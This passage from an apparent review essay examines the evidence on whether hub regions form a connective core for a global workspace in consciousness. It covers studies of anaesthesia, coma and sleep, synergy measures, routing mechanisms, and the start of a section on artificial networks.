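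Functional hub disruption is also not specific to coma. *Functional hub disruption emphasizes consciousness recovery in severe traumatic brain injury* analysed 24 patients' networks as they left intensive care. The networks differed significantly from those of healthy people, although 15 of the patients were conscious and the other nine were minimally conscious, showing some signs of awareness. Since an injured brain can have disrupted hubs and still support consciousness, the useful question is whether the disruption is greater, or in different places, when consciousness is absent.

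*The role of coupling among brain regions* compared patients with longer-lasting disorders of consciousness (coma, a vegetative state and a minimally conscious state). Patients with more severely impaired consciousness had progressively lower connectivity within and between the default mode network and the "mesocircuit", which links the frontal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. This gradient fits the hypothesis better than a simple difference between patients and healthy people would. But patients with less consciousness may also have more extensive injuries, which could produce the same gradient.

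*Disrupted multi-scale topological organization of directed functional brain networks* used time delays between MRI signals to estimate the direction of links. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the precuneus had fewer incoming links than in healthy people but more outgoing ones. Fewer incoming links would be expected if a core no longer received information from the rest of the brain, but the increase in outgoing links is hard to reconcile with a failure of broadcast. The order of the signals may not match the order in which the neurons were active, because blood flow responds at different speeds in different regions.

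### Hubs under propofol

Propofol, an anaesthetic given through a vein, makes people unconscious without injuring them. It also lets researchers compare the same person before and after losing consciousness.

*Reorganisation of Brain Hubs across Altered States of Consciousness* compared the brain when awake, under light propofol sedation and under moderate propofol sedation. The hub disruption index was negative in every comparison, including between the two levels of sedation. Hubs lost the most strength, while other regions tended to gain. These results agree with the coma study and are not complicated by brain damage.

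But the timing and location of the changes do not fit the hypothesis well. People under light sedation are usually still conscious, so the hubs began to change before consciousness was lost. The regions that lost the most were visual, auditory, and touch and movement areas, while subcortical regions gained. The sensory areas may look like hubs at rest only because many of them are active together, and propofol may simply have reduced that shared activity.

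*Topographic Reconfiguration of Local and Shared Information in Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness* followed 15 people from wakefulness to deep sedation and back, measuring how varied each region's signal was and how much information the region shared with others. In the waking brain, regions with more varied signals also shared more information. Propofol broke this relationship and disrupted the local signals of hubs more than those of other regions. A region with a less varied signal has less information to broadcast, even if its connections still work.

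Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It follows fast changes better than MRI but locates them less precisely. *Functional and Topological Conditions for Explosive Synchronization Develop in Human Brain Networks* reports an EEG study in which the main hubs of people resting with their eyes closed were at the back of the head. Anaesthesia suppressed these hubs, and their betweenness rose again as consciousness returned. Efficiency also fell and modularity rose under anaesthesia, which did not happen in Achard and colleagues' coma patients, so a change in these global measures is not a consistent sign of unconsciousness.

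The alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) is also strongest at the back of the head when a person's eyes are closed, which may partly explain the hubs there. However, a separate analysis of the same recordings found no consistent shift of alpha power towards the front under anaesthesia, so a simple movement of the rhythm can't easily explain why the hubs weakened.

Other EEG studies have found that hubs shift from parietal to frontal areas under propofol. *Normal Brain Response to Propofol in Advance of Recovery* reports this shift in a patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, a newer name for the vegetative state. The estimated flow of information also changed, running mainly from the back of the brain to the front. Most of the EEG measures returned to their earlier values after the drug.

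A frontal hub under anaesthesia is a problem for Dehaene and Changeux's version of the workspace, in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important. They could reply that a hub in a network of correlations need not be broadcasting anything. But if so, the shift of hubs away from parietal areas is equally poor evidence that broadcast has failed there.

The shift also doesn't occur in everyone. *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* describes two patients with disorders of consciousness whose hubs became concentrated at the back of the brain under propofol. These cases show that researchers can't safely use the location of a person's hubs to infer whether that person is conscious. Two cases are too few to overturn the general pattern, though, and injury may have changed how these brains respond to the drug.

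### Unconscious or only unresponsive?

The patient whose hubs moved forwards under propofol later recovered consciousness. Doctors had seen no behavioural sign of awareness, yet the drug changed the patient's EEG much as it does in healthy people. Behaviour alone can't show whether the patient was already conscious to some extent or the brain had regained some of its normal organisation before awareness returned.

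Most of the research has difficulty separating the loss of consciousness from other changes. Doctors distinguish arousal, or being awake, from awareness, or having experiences. Patients in a coma appear to lack both, while patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. General anaesthesia usually removes arousal and responsiveness together. A difference between a waking brain and an anaesthetised one could therefore reflect a change in arousal, awareness or responsiveness, or an effect of the drug unrelated to consciousness.

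In *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal coordination* (2019), Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues tried to separate consciousness from behaviour. They studied a large sample of patients and anaesthetised volunteers, tracking how brain signals moved together or in opposite directions from one moment to the next. Conscious people characteristically showed a complex pattern containing both kinds of movement. They then compared two groups of patients who seemed equally unresponsive at the bedside. In the scanner, one group could imagine playing tennis when asked, which showed that they were conscious.

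According to *A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics in the human*, this comparison still doesn't separate consciousness from other abilities. Imagining a game of tennis on request is demanding even for healthy people, so patients who can do it must have considerable cognitive function left. The brain pattern might reflect that function, or the ability to respond in some way, rather than consciousness itself.

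This objection is less serious for Shanahan because he wants the core to explain cognitive integration as well as consciousness, so a pattern that reflects complex cognition would still be relevant. A bigger problem is that a pattern across the whole brain doesn't identify a core. Activity that rises together in some regions while falling in others might resemble a coalition excluding its rivals, but the same pattern could arise without hubs.

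López-González, Panda and colleagues (2021) report in *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs* that losing consciousness makes hubs less stable and brain dynamics less varied. In Gollo and colleagues' simulations, hubs were steady mainly because they received so many inputs. A hub might therefore become less stable because its inputs have weakened or become less organised, even if the hub itself works normally.

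Researchers can study sleep without the effects of drugs or injuries, but sleeping people are not always unconscious. People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams, even though they had been still and unresponsive. Network differences between wakefulness and non-REM sleep might therefore reflect a loss of arousal or of contact with the outside world rather than a loss of experience.

Researchers can use this by waking people repeatedly from the same stage of sleep and asking what they had been experiencing. If the core matters for consciousness, it should be more active as a medium of communication before people report a dream than before they report nothing. Some people may forget their dreams before reporting them, so the group reporting nothing would probably include some who had been conscious, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

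People who are unresponsive under anaesthesia may also be conscious. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, note that up to 27 per cent of people report dreaming during anaesthesia. Some have performed mental imagery tasks while unresponsive. If a quarter of 16 volunteers were dreaming, the group average would include four conscious people.

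### Copying information or combining it

Most of these studies identify hubs from correlations, but two regions with strongly correlated signals may merely be carrying the same information. A workspace should also combine information from different sources, so researchers need a measure that distinguishes combining information from copying it.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose two sources, *X* and *Y*, together give information about a target, *Z*. Partial information decomposition divides this information into four parts:

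I(*X*, *Y*; *Z*) = redundancy + unique information from *X* + unique information from *Y* + synergy.

*Redundancy* is information that each of two sources provides separately, and *synergy* is information available only from both together. When a person closes one eye, much of the view stays the same because the two eyes provide redundant information about it. Comparing the eyes' slightly different images also gives information about depth, which is synergistic because it requires both eyes.

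The exclusive-or function is an example of pure synergy. For two fair coin tosses, the target is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they land the same.

| Coin *X* | Coin *Y* | Target *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only *X* still has an even chance of guessing *Z*, so *X* alone gives no information about *Z*, and neither does *Y* alone. Someone who sees both coins knows *Z* for certain, which is one bit of information, all of it synergy. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* were always identical, each source alone would give the whole bit, and all of it would be redundancy.

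Real signals usually contain a mixture, which is harder to divide. The information from *X* alone is its unique information plus the redundancy, and the same is true of *Y*. Researchers can therefore measure three quantities (the information from *X*, from *Y* and from both), but they have four unknown parts to find. The measurements fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

synergy − redundancy = I(*X*, *Y*; *Z*) − I(*X*; *Z*) − I(*Y*; *Z*).

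Researchers must choose a definition of redundancy to find the separate amounts. Different definitions can give different answers, so any map of synergy in the brain depends partly on that choice.

Luppi and colleagues apply this idea to activity over time, with the past states of two brain regions as the sources and the future of the same regions as the target. For example, two regions might each switch on and off at random, but usually stay matched or stay different for a long time. One region's past doesn't help predict what will happen next, but the past of both regions shows whether they currently match, and so whether they will probably match at the next moment. This information is synergistic in both the past and the future, because neither region carries it alone.

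### A synergistic core

An earlier study by Luppi and his colleagues, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), used this method to map the human brain. Redundant interactions were mainly associated with sensory and movement processing, in modules whose regions are structurally connected. Synergistic interactions were associated with complex cognition and with networks that combine different kinds of information. Human brains used synergy more than those of other primates, and the cortical areas richest in synergy had also expanded most in human evolution.

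These results give Shanahan's theory a measure of whether regions integrate information, which maps of fibres don't provide. They also complicate the link to anatomy. If redundancy goes with strong structural coupling, the regions with the most synergy need not be those with the most direct connections to one another, so the synergistic core and the connective core could overlap only partly.

In 2024 Luppi and colleagues proposed that regions of the synergistic core play two roles in a global workspace. Gateways gather information from many modules, and broadcasters send the combined result back out. To identify these regions, the team analysed resting MRI scans of 100 people, divided each brain into 454 regions and calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair.

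They started with regions where synergy was high compared with redundancy. They then calculated two participation coefficients for each region, one from its synergistic interactions and one from its redundant ones. A region that ranked higher for synergy was a gateway, and one that ranked higher for redundancy was a broadcaster. They reasoned that a gateway must combine different information from many modules, whereas a broadcaster gives many modules the same information.

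| | Gateways | Broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions spread across modules | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Main location | Default mode network | Executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex |
| Integration when consciousness is lost | Falls | No consistent change |

The broadcasters' location fits Dehaene and Changeux's emphasis on the prefrontal cortex. Luppi and colleagues say their results confirm and expand Shanahan's connective core hypothesis. The results do expand it, because Shanahan didn't divide the core's functions between two sets of regions. But "confirm" is too strong, because Luppi and colleagues identified the regions by their activity and didn't test whether they form a densely connected set of anatomical hubs.

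The names "gateway" and "broadcaster" also imply a direction that the measure can't detect. Two regions can carry redundant information because one sends it to the other or because a third sends the same signal to both. A region with redundant links to many modules might therefore be receiving information from them rather than broadcasting it. The 100 people were resting, when the default mode network is especially active, and Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the network's importance and understate that of the executive control network.

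### What anaesthesia and injury have in common

Luppi and colleagues then looked for changes that occur regardless of how consciousness is lost. They used scans of 15 volunteers (16 according to their methods section) before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and scans of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness, selected from 71 recruited. During anaesthesia, the volunteers no longer responded to speech, and only physical stimulation could rouse them.

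For each pair of regions, they calculated the revised measure of integrated information that Mediano and colleagues had used on Shanahan's oscillator network. They compared the patients with awake volunteers, and the anaesthetised volunteers with themselves before the drug and after recovery. They counted a change only if it appeared in all three comparisons, so an effect of lasting injury alone or of propofol alone would not count.

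Integrated information fell between regions in the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. All the regions with consistent reductions were gateways, and none were broadcasters. The reductions in the medial prefrontal cortex and around the precuneus remained after changes to the brain map and statistical thresholds. Of all the findings in people, this comes closest to what the hypothesis predicts, because likely members of the core lose integration when either of two causes removes consciousness, and regain it when anaesthesia wears off.

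The result for the inferior parietal cortex seems to contradict Achard and colleagues' finding that the region gained links in coma, but both could be right. Correlation mainly reflects redundancy, so a region can correlate with more of the brain while combining less information with it. The earlier hub studies may have mostly measured how widely regions share the same signal.

These findings have several limitations. The patient group included people in a minimally conscious state, who by definition show some awareness, so the study didn't compare only conscious and unconscious people. The patients also continued to take their prescribed medication, and their scans went through an extra step to remove movement artefacts. The comparisons within the same volunteers avoid these problems but include only 15 people, each scanned for eight minutes per condition.

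Among the broadcasters, the lateral prefrontal cortex showed a net increase in integrated information, but Luppi and colleagues found no increase that held up across all their analyses, so it may not be real. The lack of a clear loss is still surprising, because if consciousness depends on broadcast, one might expect the broadcasters to lose the most. A defender of the workspace could reply that broadcasters have nothing useful to send if the gateways have stopped combining information, but the study didn't measure what any region was sending.

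*Consciousness-specific dynamic interactions of brain integration and functional diversity* also found changes in the posterior part of the default mode network after propofol, lack of oxygen and physical injury. Regions there became less able to integrate information, and their connections became less varied. These effects were strongest when the brain as a whole was most integrated, so averaging a scan over several minutes could hide them.

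### A shared prediction

Tononi's integrated information theory also predicts that integration falls when consciousness is lost. Luppi and colleagues based their measure on an earlier version of that theory, so their main result can't support global workspace theory over it. They present the result as a step towards reconciling the two theories.

The result also depends on the measure of integration. The original measure, without Mediano and colleagues' correction, showed no reductions common to anaesthesia and brain injury, only increases. Luppi and colleagues take this as evidence that the revised measure is better. There are good mathematical reasons to prefer it, but its agreement with the expected result is weaker support, because the study was meant to test whether that result would appear.

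Measures that don't involve hubs may track consciousness just as well. The perturbational complexity index measures how complex the brain's electrical response is to a brief magnetic pulse. It is one of the best ways to distinguish conscious from unconscious people. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, argue that the complexity of activity across space and time can quantify consciousness without the pulse. A working connective core might produce this complexity, but many other arrangements might too.

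Integrated information theory doesn't require a workspace for consciousness, whereas Shanahan's hypothesis requires processes to influence one another through the core. To test between them, researchers would need to disrupt communication through the core while leaving overall integration nearly unchanged, or reduce integration by the same amount elsewhere. Propofol can't do either because it acts on much of the brain at once.

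### Waking an anaesthetised brain

Stimulating a particular brain region tests more directly what causes consciousness to return. Luppi and colleagues describe several experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the central thalamus of anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys woke while the anaesthetic was still acting, and their brain activity moved back towards its waking pattern. Similar stimulation has improved the behaviour of human patients with disorders of consciousness.

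In these experiments, the network changes reversed while the drug was still in the bloodstream. This shows that the changes depend at least partly on whether the animal is awake, so the drug's presence alone can't explain the results of the hub studies.

Experiments that wake animals by stimulating the central thalamus don't show that the thalamus is part of a connective core, although it belongs to van den Heuvel and Sporns's rich club. The central thalamus also helps to control arousal, so stimulating it could wake an animal in the way that switching on the power starts a computer network. The computers need the power supply, but it doesn't carry messages between them.

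Evidence from rats suggests that the thalamus is not the only place where stimulation can reverse anaesthesia. Researchers woke rats from the anaesthetic sevoflurane by applying carbachol, a drug that imitates the brain chemical acetylcholine, to the frontal cortex. This fits theories that give the frontal cortex an important role in consciousness, but acetylcholine also promotes arousal, so a general increase in arousal may explain the result.

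If consciousness requires the core as well as arousal, restoring arousal alone should not restore consciousness. Researchers could test this by stimulating the central thalamus of an anaesthetised monkey while temporarily silencing most of its cortical hubs, and in other sessions silencing an equal amount of cortex elsewhere. If the animal solved unfamiliar problems equally well in both conditions, the return of hub activity in the earlier experiments would look like a consequence of waking up.

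## Is broadcast done by fixed hubs or by routing that changes with content?

Hub regions might pass on every content in the same way, or they might connect different processes from one moment to the next, and we can't tell which from a list of the hubs. Workspace theorists disagree about this, and about whether broadcast needs a particular set of regions at all.

### Three views

The simplest view is that a fixed set of hubs carries every broadcast, whether the content is a face, a sound or a memory. Gustavo Deco and his colleagues come closest to this view, because they look for the workspace in the regions that do the same job in every task.

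On another view, any region can become the source of a broadcast. Baars moved toward this view in his later writing, where he argued that no single anatomical hub could be the workspace. He treated the workspace as a function that different parts of the cortex and thalamus could perform at different times.

A third view is that a fixed core supplies the paths while another mechanism selects which to use. Synchrony could do this, and so could gating, in which one group of neurons controls whether another group passes signals on.

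All three views allow a sound to start in the auditory cortex. They differ over what happens next.

| View | Do different contents pass through the same regions? | Do those regions change partners with the content? | What would silencing most of them do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hubs | Yes | No | Stop every broadcast |
| Any region as source | No | Yes | Stop only the contents that start there |
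| Fixed core, changing routes | Yes | Yes | Stop every broadcast |

Shanahan's text fits the routing view best. In his 2012 paper, he describes the core as a communications infrastructure "capable of routing information and influence between any two brain processes". Any coalition can come to drive the core, and he calls synchronous oscillation a likely feature of the activity that holds a coalition together. He doesn't explain how the core selects a route.

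Dehaene and Changeux's version is similar. Mashour and colleagues call the workspace a distributed "router" and deny that conscious access happens in any one part of it.

Routing that changes with content weakens Shanahan's argument that the brain's wiring, unlike the Internet's, is good evidence of where information goes. If the core can connect any two processes, a map of the brain's wiring shows that each process can reach the core, but not which processes are exchanging information through it. The neuroscientist Michael Cole even compares flexible hubs to "a large Internet traffic router" in WashU's *Brain's flexible hub network helps humans adapt*.

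### Regions common to rest and seven tasks

Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) made the most direct search for a fixed workspace in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*. They used scans of 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks, including gambling, language and working memory. They divided each brain into 80 regions and estimated how much information flowed from each region to every other.

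Their measure is based on prediction. The flow from region *X* to region *Y* is

*F* = I(*Y*'s next value; *X*'s past | *Y*'s past) / I(*Y*'s next value; *X*'s past and *Y*'s past).

The numerator is the information about *Y*'s next value that *X*'s past adds to *Y*'s own past. The denominator is the information that both pasts give together. Suppose *Y*'s past alone gives 0.6 bits and both pasts together give 0.8 bits. *X* then adds 0.2 bits, so the flow is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Deco and colleagues used ten past time points, or about seven seconds. To exclude chance results, they repeated the calculation after shifting the two signals in time, which keeps each signal's pattern but breaks any link between them.

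Sensory areas sent out the most information, and their outgoing flow was similar in every task. Regions that combine several kinds of information received the most, and their incoming flow varied more between tasks.

Deco and colleagues then looked for a "functional rich club" in each condition. They scored a set of regions by adding the flow among its members to the total flow into them, and subtracting the total flow out of them. If *W* is the flow within the set, *A* the flow arriving from outside and *D* the flow departing to the outside, the score is

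*W* + (*W* + *A*) − (*W* + *D*) = *W* + *A* − *D*.

They started with the region that received the most and added others until a larger club no longer scored significantly better than clubs with a random last member. The workspace, by their definition, is the set of regions that belong to the club in all eight conditions. It has eight members:

- the left precuneus, the left posterior cingulate cortex, and the isthmus of the cingulate cortex on both sides
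- the left putamen and left nucleus accumbens
- the right hippocampus and right amygdala.

Eight shared members is far more than chance would produce. If each club had ten members picked at random from the 80 regions, almost no region would appear in all eight clubs. But the clubs come from the same people, so they aren't independent. A region whose blood flow responds slowly would seem to receive information in every task.

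The result gives little support to the idea that a fixed set of *anatomical* hubs does the broadcasting. Of the workspace regions, only the left precuneus and the right isthmus belonged to the anatomical rich club that Deco and colleagues found on the same 80-region map. The workspace did not include the thalamus or superior frontal cortex, which were in the rich club, or any part of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

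A more serious problem is that the scoring formula penalises broadcast. Suppose a club has an internal flow of 4, receives 10 and sends out 2. Its score is 12. If it sent out as much as it received, its score would fall to 4. A workspace in Baars's sense both gathers and distributes information, so the method would favour a set of regions that mainly receive over a real workspace. The eight regions are perhaps better compared with Luppi's gateways, which gather information and also lie mainly in the default mode network.

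### Removing the club from a simulation

Deco and colleagues tested the club's importance in a simulated resting brain. They modelled each region as an oscillator and adjusted the strengths of the anatomical connections until the simulated flows resembled the measured ones, reaching a correlation of 0.6.

Removing the ten members of the resting club worsened the match with the measured flows by 0.28, compared with 0.16 for removing other regions. The gap was much the same when the other regions were chosen from those that receive a lot of information, so heavy incoming flow can't fully explain it. Removing only four members did no more harm than removing four other regions, but removing five did.

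This agrees with Shanahan's expectation that a core with several routes should survive partial damage. But the simulation modelled the brain at rest, with no task to integrate information for, and Deco and colleagues judged it by how closely its flows resembled those of an intact brain. A worse match shows that the club matters to the overall pattern of flow, but doesn't show that a particular content failed to reach the rest of the brain.

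The scans are also too slow to follow a broadcast. Deco and colleagues acknowledge that ignition typically takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Their scanner took one measurement every 720 milliseconds, so a route that changed several times a second would look fixed.

### Regions that change partners

In *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control*, Cole, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) looked for what changes across tasks, rather than what stays the same, as Deco and colleagues did. They focused on the frontoparietal network, which consists mainly of lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex and is most active when people do something new.

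Fifteen people performed 64 tasks while being scanned. Each task combined one of four logical rules, one of four rules about the senses and one of four rules about which finger to use. In one task, people read two words and judged whether the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for both. They pressed with the left index finger if it was, as with "grape" and "apple", and with the left middle finger if it wasn't, as with "leaf" and "candy". Each person had practised four of the tasks, and the other 60 were new to them.

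Cole and colleagues estimated the strength of the functional connection between every pair of 264 regions in each of 64 tasks. They calculated the standard deviation of each connection's strength across the tasks, then averaged this over all of a region's connections. A region with many strong but constant connections would score low.

The frontoparietal network had the highest score of the ten networks compared, at 0.40, against an average of 0.36 for the whole brain. The difference was only 11 per cent, but it was consistent across people. The network's connections with all nine other networks also varied. Some other control networks were about as active during the tasks, but their connections changed less, so activity alone doesn't explain the result.

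Because the variation could still be noise, Cole and colleagues checked whether tasks that shared more rules also produced more similar patterns of connections. They did, at four of the five thresholds tested. This would be expected if the network reuses part of a pattern whenever a rule recurs. Such reuse could help people combine familiar skills in a new task, as Shanahan wanted the core to do.

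A further test by Cole and colleagues is less convincing than it looks. They trained a program on the new tasks, then tested whether it could identify the practised ones from the frontoparietal network's connections.

| What the program had to identify | Correct | Expected by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | 33.3% | 25% |
| Sensory rule | 31.7% | 25% |
| Finger rule | 40% | 25% |
| Exact task | 5% | 1.56% |

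The result for the sensory rule was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). For the finger rule, the program used only connections with the motor network, and the motor network's own connections did slightly better, at 41.7 per cent. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 60, the number of cases that 15 people with four practised tasks each would provide. If there were 60 cases, the program identified the exact task in three of them, and guessing would get about one right. Guessing would get three or more right about 7 per cent of the time, although Cole and colleagues report *p* = 0.013.

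The case for flexible partners therefore rests more on the variation in connections and the similarity between related tasks. Cocuzza, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Coordinator and Switcher Hubs for Adaptive Task Control*, later distinguished two kinds of flexibility. Regions in the frontoparietal network varied their connections to other networks but kept their connections to one another. Regions in the cingulo-opercular network, which is also a control network, weakened their connections to one another and temporarily joined other networks. The frontoparietal pattern is closer to a connective core, whose hubs have to stay connected to each other.

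Neither study shows what information the connections carried, or in which direction. Cole and colleagues varied the rules of the task but used words and finger presses throughout. Their results show that routing changes with what a person is trying to do, but they did not test whether it changes with what the person is conscious of.

### A router made of neurons

A simulation in *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) shows one way a fixed set of neurons could connect different processes at different times. Shanahan cites it as a model of how the core might let processes communicate.

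Zylberberg and colleagues' network of spiking neurons had two senses, a set of possible responses and a "router" between them. A separate group of task-setting neurons stored the current instructions. When a stimulus appeared, activity passed up through several sensory layers, and the highest layer kept it going for a while. The sensory neurons excited router neurons, but a router neuron could build up enough activity to trigger a response only if it also received input from the task-setting neurons. When the researchers disconnected the senses from the task-setting neurons, the stimulus still produced strong sensory activity, but the router never built up enough activity to trigger a response.

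The wiring stayed the same throughout. The instructions determined which of the existing paths was open.

The simulation also reproduced a well-known limit on doing two things at once, which is that people respond late to the second of two stimuli presented in quick succession. When the stimuli were 100 milliseconds apart, the sensory layers processed both in parallel. But the task-setting neurons for the two tasks inhibited each other, so the second task's router neurons could not pass its signal on. Information about the second stimulus stayed in the sensory layers until the first response reset the system.

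Competition of this kind, among the neurons that control the router, could supply the mechanism for exclusion that Shanahan's hypothesis lacks.

However, the model doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, because it has a separate group of router neurons for every combination of stimulus and response. With 100 stimuli and 100 responses, it would need 10,000 groups, and the connective core was supposed to make such dedicated circuits unnecessary. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated only two tasks. They say a fully flexible router would need heavily overlapping groups, but they didn't build one.

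The router may include regions below the cortex. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* reports that doing two tasks at once most consistently changed the transfer of information from the putamen to the pre-supplementary motor area, near the midline of the frontal lobe. The putamen belongs to both Deco and colleagues' workspace and van den Heuvel and Sporns's rich club. The dual-task study modelled only three regions in each hemisphere, so it couldn't test whether the lateral prefrontal cortex also acts as a router.

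### How information can change direction without new wiring

Gating needs extra neurons to open and close each path. *Dynamic information routing in complex networks* (Kirst, Timme and Battaglia, 2016) describes a more general mechanism, in which a network changes its routes by switching from one collective rhythm to another. In their account, small fluctuations around the regular rhythm, or "reference state", carry the information, and the reference state determines how far each fluctuation spreads.

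Two oscillators, A and B, are enough to illustrate the principle. They have the same natural speed ω and identical connections of strength *K*:

dθ_A/dt = ω + *K* g(θ_B − θ_A)

dθ_B/dt = ω + *K* g(θ_A − θ_B).

The function g gives the effect of one oscillator on the other at each phase difference. For this illustration, let g(φ) = −sin 2φ − 2 cos φ.

The oscillators first settle into a rhythm. If δ = θ_B − θ_A is B's lead over A, subtracting the first equation from the second gives

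dδ/dt = 2*K* sin 2δ.

The lead stops changing at several values, but only two are stable, δ = π/2 and δ = −π/2. The oscillators therefore end up a quarter of a cycle apart, with either B or A ahead, and the wiring favours neither outcome.

If a small signal nudges B, its effect on A's speed is *K* times the slope of g at the current phase difference. The slope is −2 cos 2φ + 2 sin φ, which equals 4 at π/2 and 0 at −π/2. The phase difference is δ measured from A and −δ measured from B, so the strength of influence differs between the two directions.

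| Rhythm | Effect of a small change in B on A | Effect of a small change in A on B |
|---|---|---|
| B ahead by a quarter of a cycle | 4*K* | 0 |
| A ahead by a quarter of a cycle | 0 | 4*K* |

While B is ahead, A responds to small changes in B, but B hardly responds to small changes in A, so information flows from B to A. If a single strong pulse sets B back by slightly more than a quarter of a cycle, A is then slightly ahead, and its lead grows until it reaches a quarter of a cycle. Information now flows from A to B, and it keeps flowing that way after the pulse has ended, even though the connections haven't changed.

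This example is unusually clean because of the function g. With most other functions, both directions would carry some information, and the switch would change only the balance between them. The principle extends the usual account of communication through coherence, because a change in relative timing can reverse a connection as well as open or close it.

Kirst and colleagues report that switching between collective states reorganises how a network shares and routes information. They measured this partly with delayed mutual information, which is how much one unit's activity reveals about another's later activity. In modular networks, they found that a local change inside one module could alter routes across the whole network. This would fit Shanahan's hypothesis, because a specialist process could change the routes information takes elsewhere in the brain without a central controller.

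The mechanism doesn't work under all conditions. *Mechanisms of Flexible Information Sharing through Noisy Oscillations* compared pairs of connected neural networks that oscillate by themselves with pairs that produce a rhythm only because noise keeps disturbing them. Two identical noise-driven networks, with equal connections and no delay between them, showed no flexible routing. Real signals take time to travel, and delays make it easier for two rhythms to settle out of step. But the presence of a rhythm isn't enough for the brain to route information this way, because routing also depends on how the rhythm arises.

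None of this requires a core, since two ordinary regions could reverse their exchange as easily as two hubs could. But a change of timing at a hub would reach further, because it could affect processes that have no direct connection.

### Where and when does a broadcast happen?

Experiments on conscious perception also help compare the views. If different contents use a common medium, they should produce some of the same brain activity once a person notices them. Mashour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sanchez and others that trained programs to tell from brain activity whether a person had noticed a sight, sound or touch. More than 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, the brain patterns for noticing were similar across the senses. Activity in visual areas helped show whether a person had noticed a sound.

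This finding is hard to explain if each content is broadcast by its own region in its own way. It is less useful for choosing between fixed hubs and changing routes, because it shows where the effects of a sound arrived but not how they got there. Some of the shared activity could also come from preparing to report the stimulus.

A larger test, published by the Cogitate Consortium in *Nature* in 2025, produced results that workspace theorists had not expected. The consortium included supporters of both workspace theory and integrated information theory, who agreed their predictions in advance. People looked at clearly visible pictures that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would contain information about what people saw, and that ignition would occur both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, since the content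 of consciousness changes at both moments.

The prefrontal cortex contained information about what kind of picture people were looking at, but little about some of the other features they saw. Ignition was also generally absent when a picture vanished.

The missing features count most against the view that a fixed prefrontal hub carries every broadcast, because a hub can't pass on details that never reach it. They fit better with a core that extends well beyond the prefrontal cortex, or with visual areas that broadcast some details themselves. Failing to detect information is also weaker evidence than detecting it, since the recordings may not distinguish between neighbouring neurons that represent different features.

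Workspace theorists can respond to the missing ignition by arguing that people had no reason to notice the moment when a picture vanished, so the change may not have entered the workspace. Earlier results make this plausible. Mashour and colleagues report that a cue given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash can make people see a flash they would otherwise have missed, so conscious access isn't tied to the timing of the stimulus. But if a broadcast can come at almost any time, or not at all when the change doesn't matter to the person, its absence at a predicted moment will rarely count against the theory. Workspace theorists had also accepted the prediction before they saw the data.

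### How much depends on the word "hub"?

Part of the dispute is about words. Researchers call regions hubs for different reasons, and they end up with different regions.

| Source | What earns a region its place | Prominent regions |
|---|---|---|
| Van den Heuvel and Sporns | Many physical connections | Precuneus, superior frontal and parietal cortex, thalamus, hippocampus, putamen |
| Deco and colleagues | Receives much and sends little, in every task | Precuneus, posterior cingulate, hippocampus, amygdala, putamen |
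| Cole and colleagues | Connections that change most between tasks | Lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex |

These results don't contradict one another. In the twelve-town example, all traffic between valleys passes through a gate town, but Northgate may send most of its traffic to Eastgate in spring and to Westgate in autumn. A researcher would correctly call Northgate a fixed hub when asking which towns always handle long journeys, and a flexible hub when asking which towns change their trading partners.

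Two questions remain however the terms are defined. The first is whether every broadcast depends on a common set of regions. If silencing the likely core left people able to notice and report sights, sounds and memories as usual, both the fixed-hub view and Shanahan's version of the routing view would be wrong. The second is whether the core's partner regions change when only the content changes.

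At present, a fixed core with changing routes fits the human evidence best. Fixed hubs alone don't explain why frontoparietal connections vary with the task, and a system in which any region can broadcast doesn't explain why noticed sights, sounds and touches have so much late activity in common. But the combined view fits partly because it can accommodate both stable and changing results. It can't be tested until someone specifies which regions form the core and what selects the route.

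An experiment could test whether routing changes with content by keeping the task the same while the content changes, as in binocular rivalry. Researchers could show a face to one eye and a house to the other while recording from likely core regions and from the areas that specialise in each. If routing changes with content, the core should exchange more information with the face area while the person sees the face, and with the house area while they see the house. If synchrony selects the route, it should change before what the person sees changes, and disturbing it should disrupt the switch even if the core stays just as active.

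## How can hubs, modules and small-world structure be measured in an artificial network?

Maps of the brain miss some connections and include false ones. Artificial networks avoid this problem because researchers can read every weight, the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. They can also record every unit's activity, remove any part and put it back. But an artificial network has no obvious equivalent of a brain region or a fibre tract, so researchers have to decide what counts as a node and what counts as an edge. That decision can determine in advance whether the network has hubs.

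### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to the numbers in each list, and the model makes its prediction from the result.

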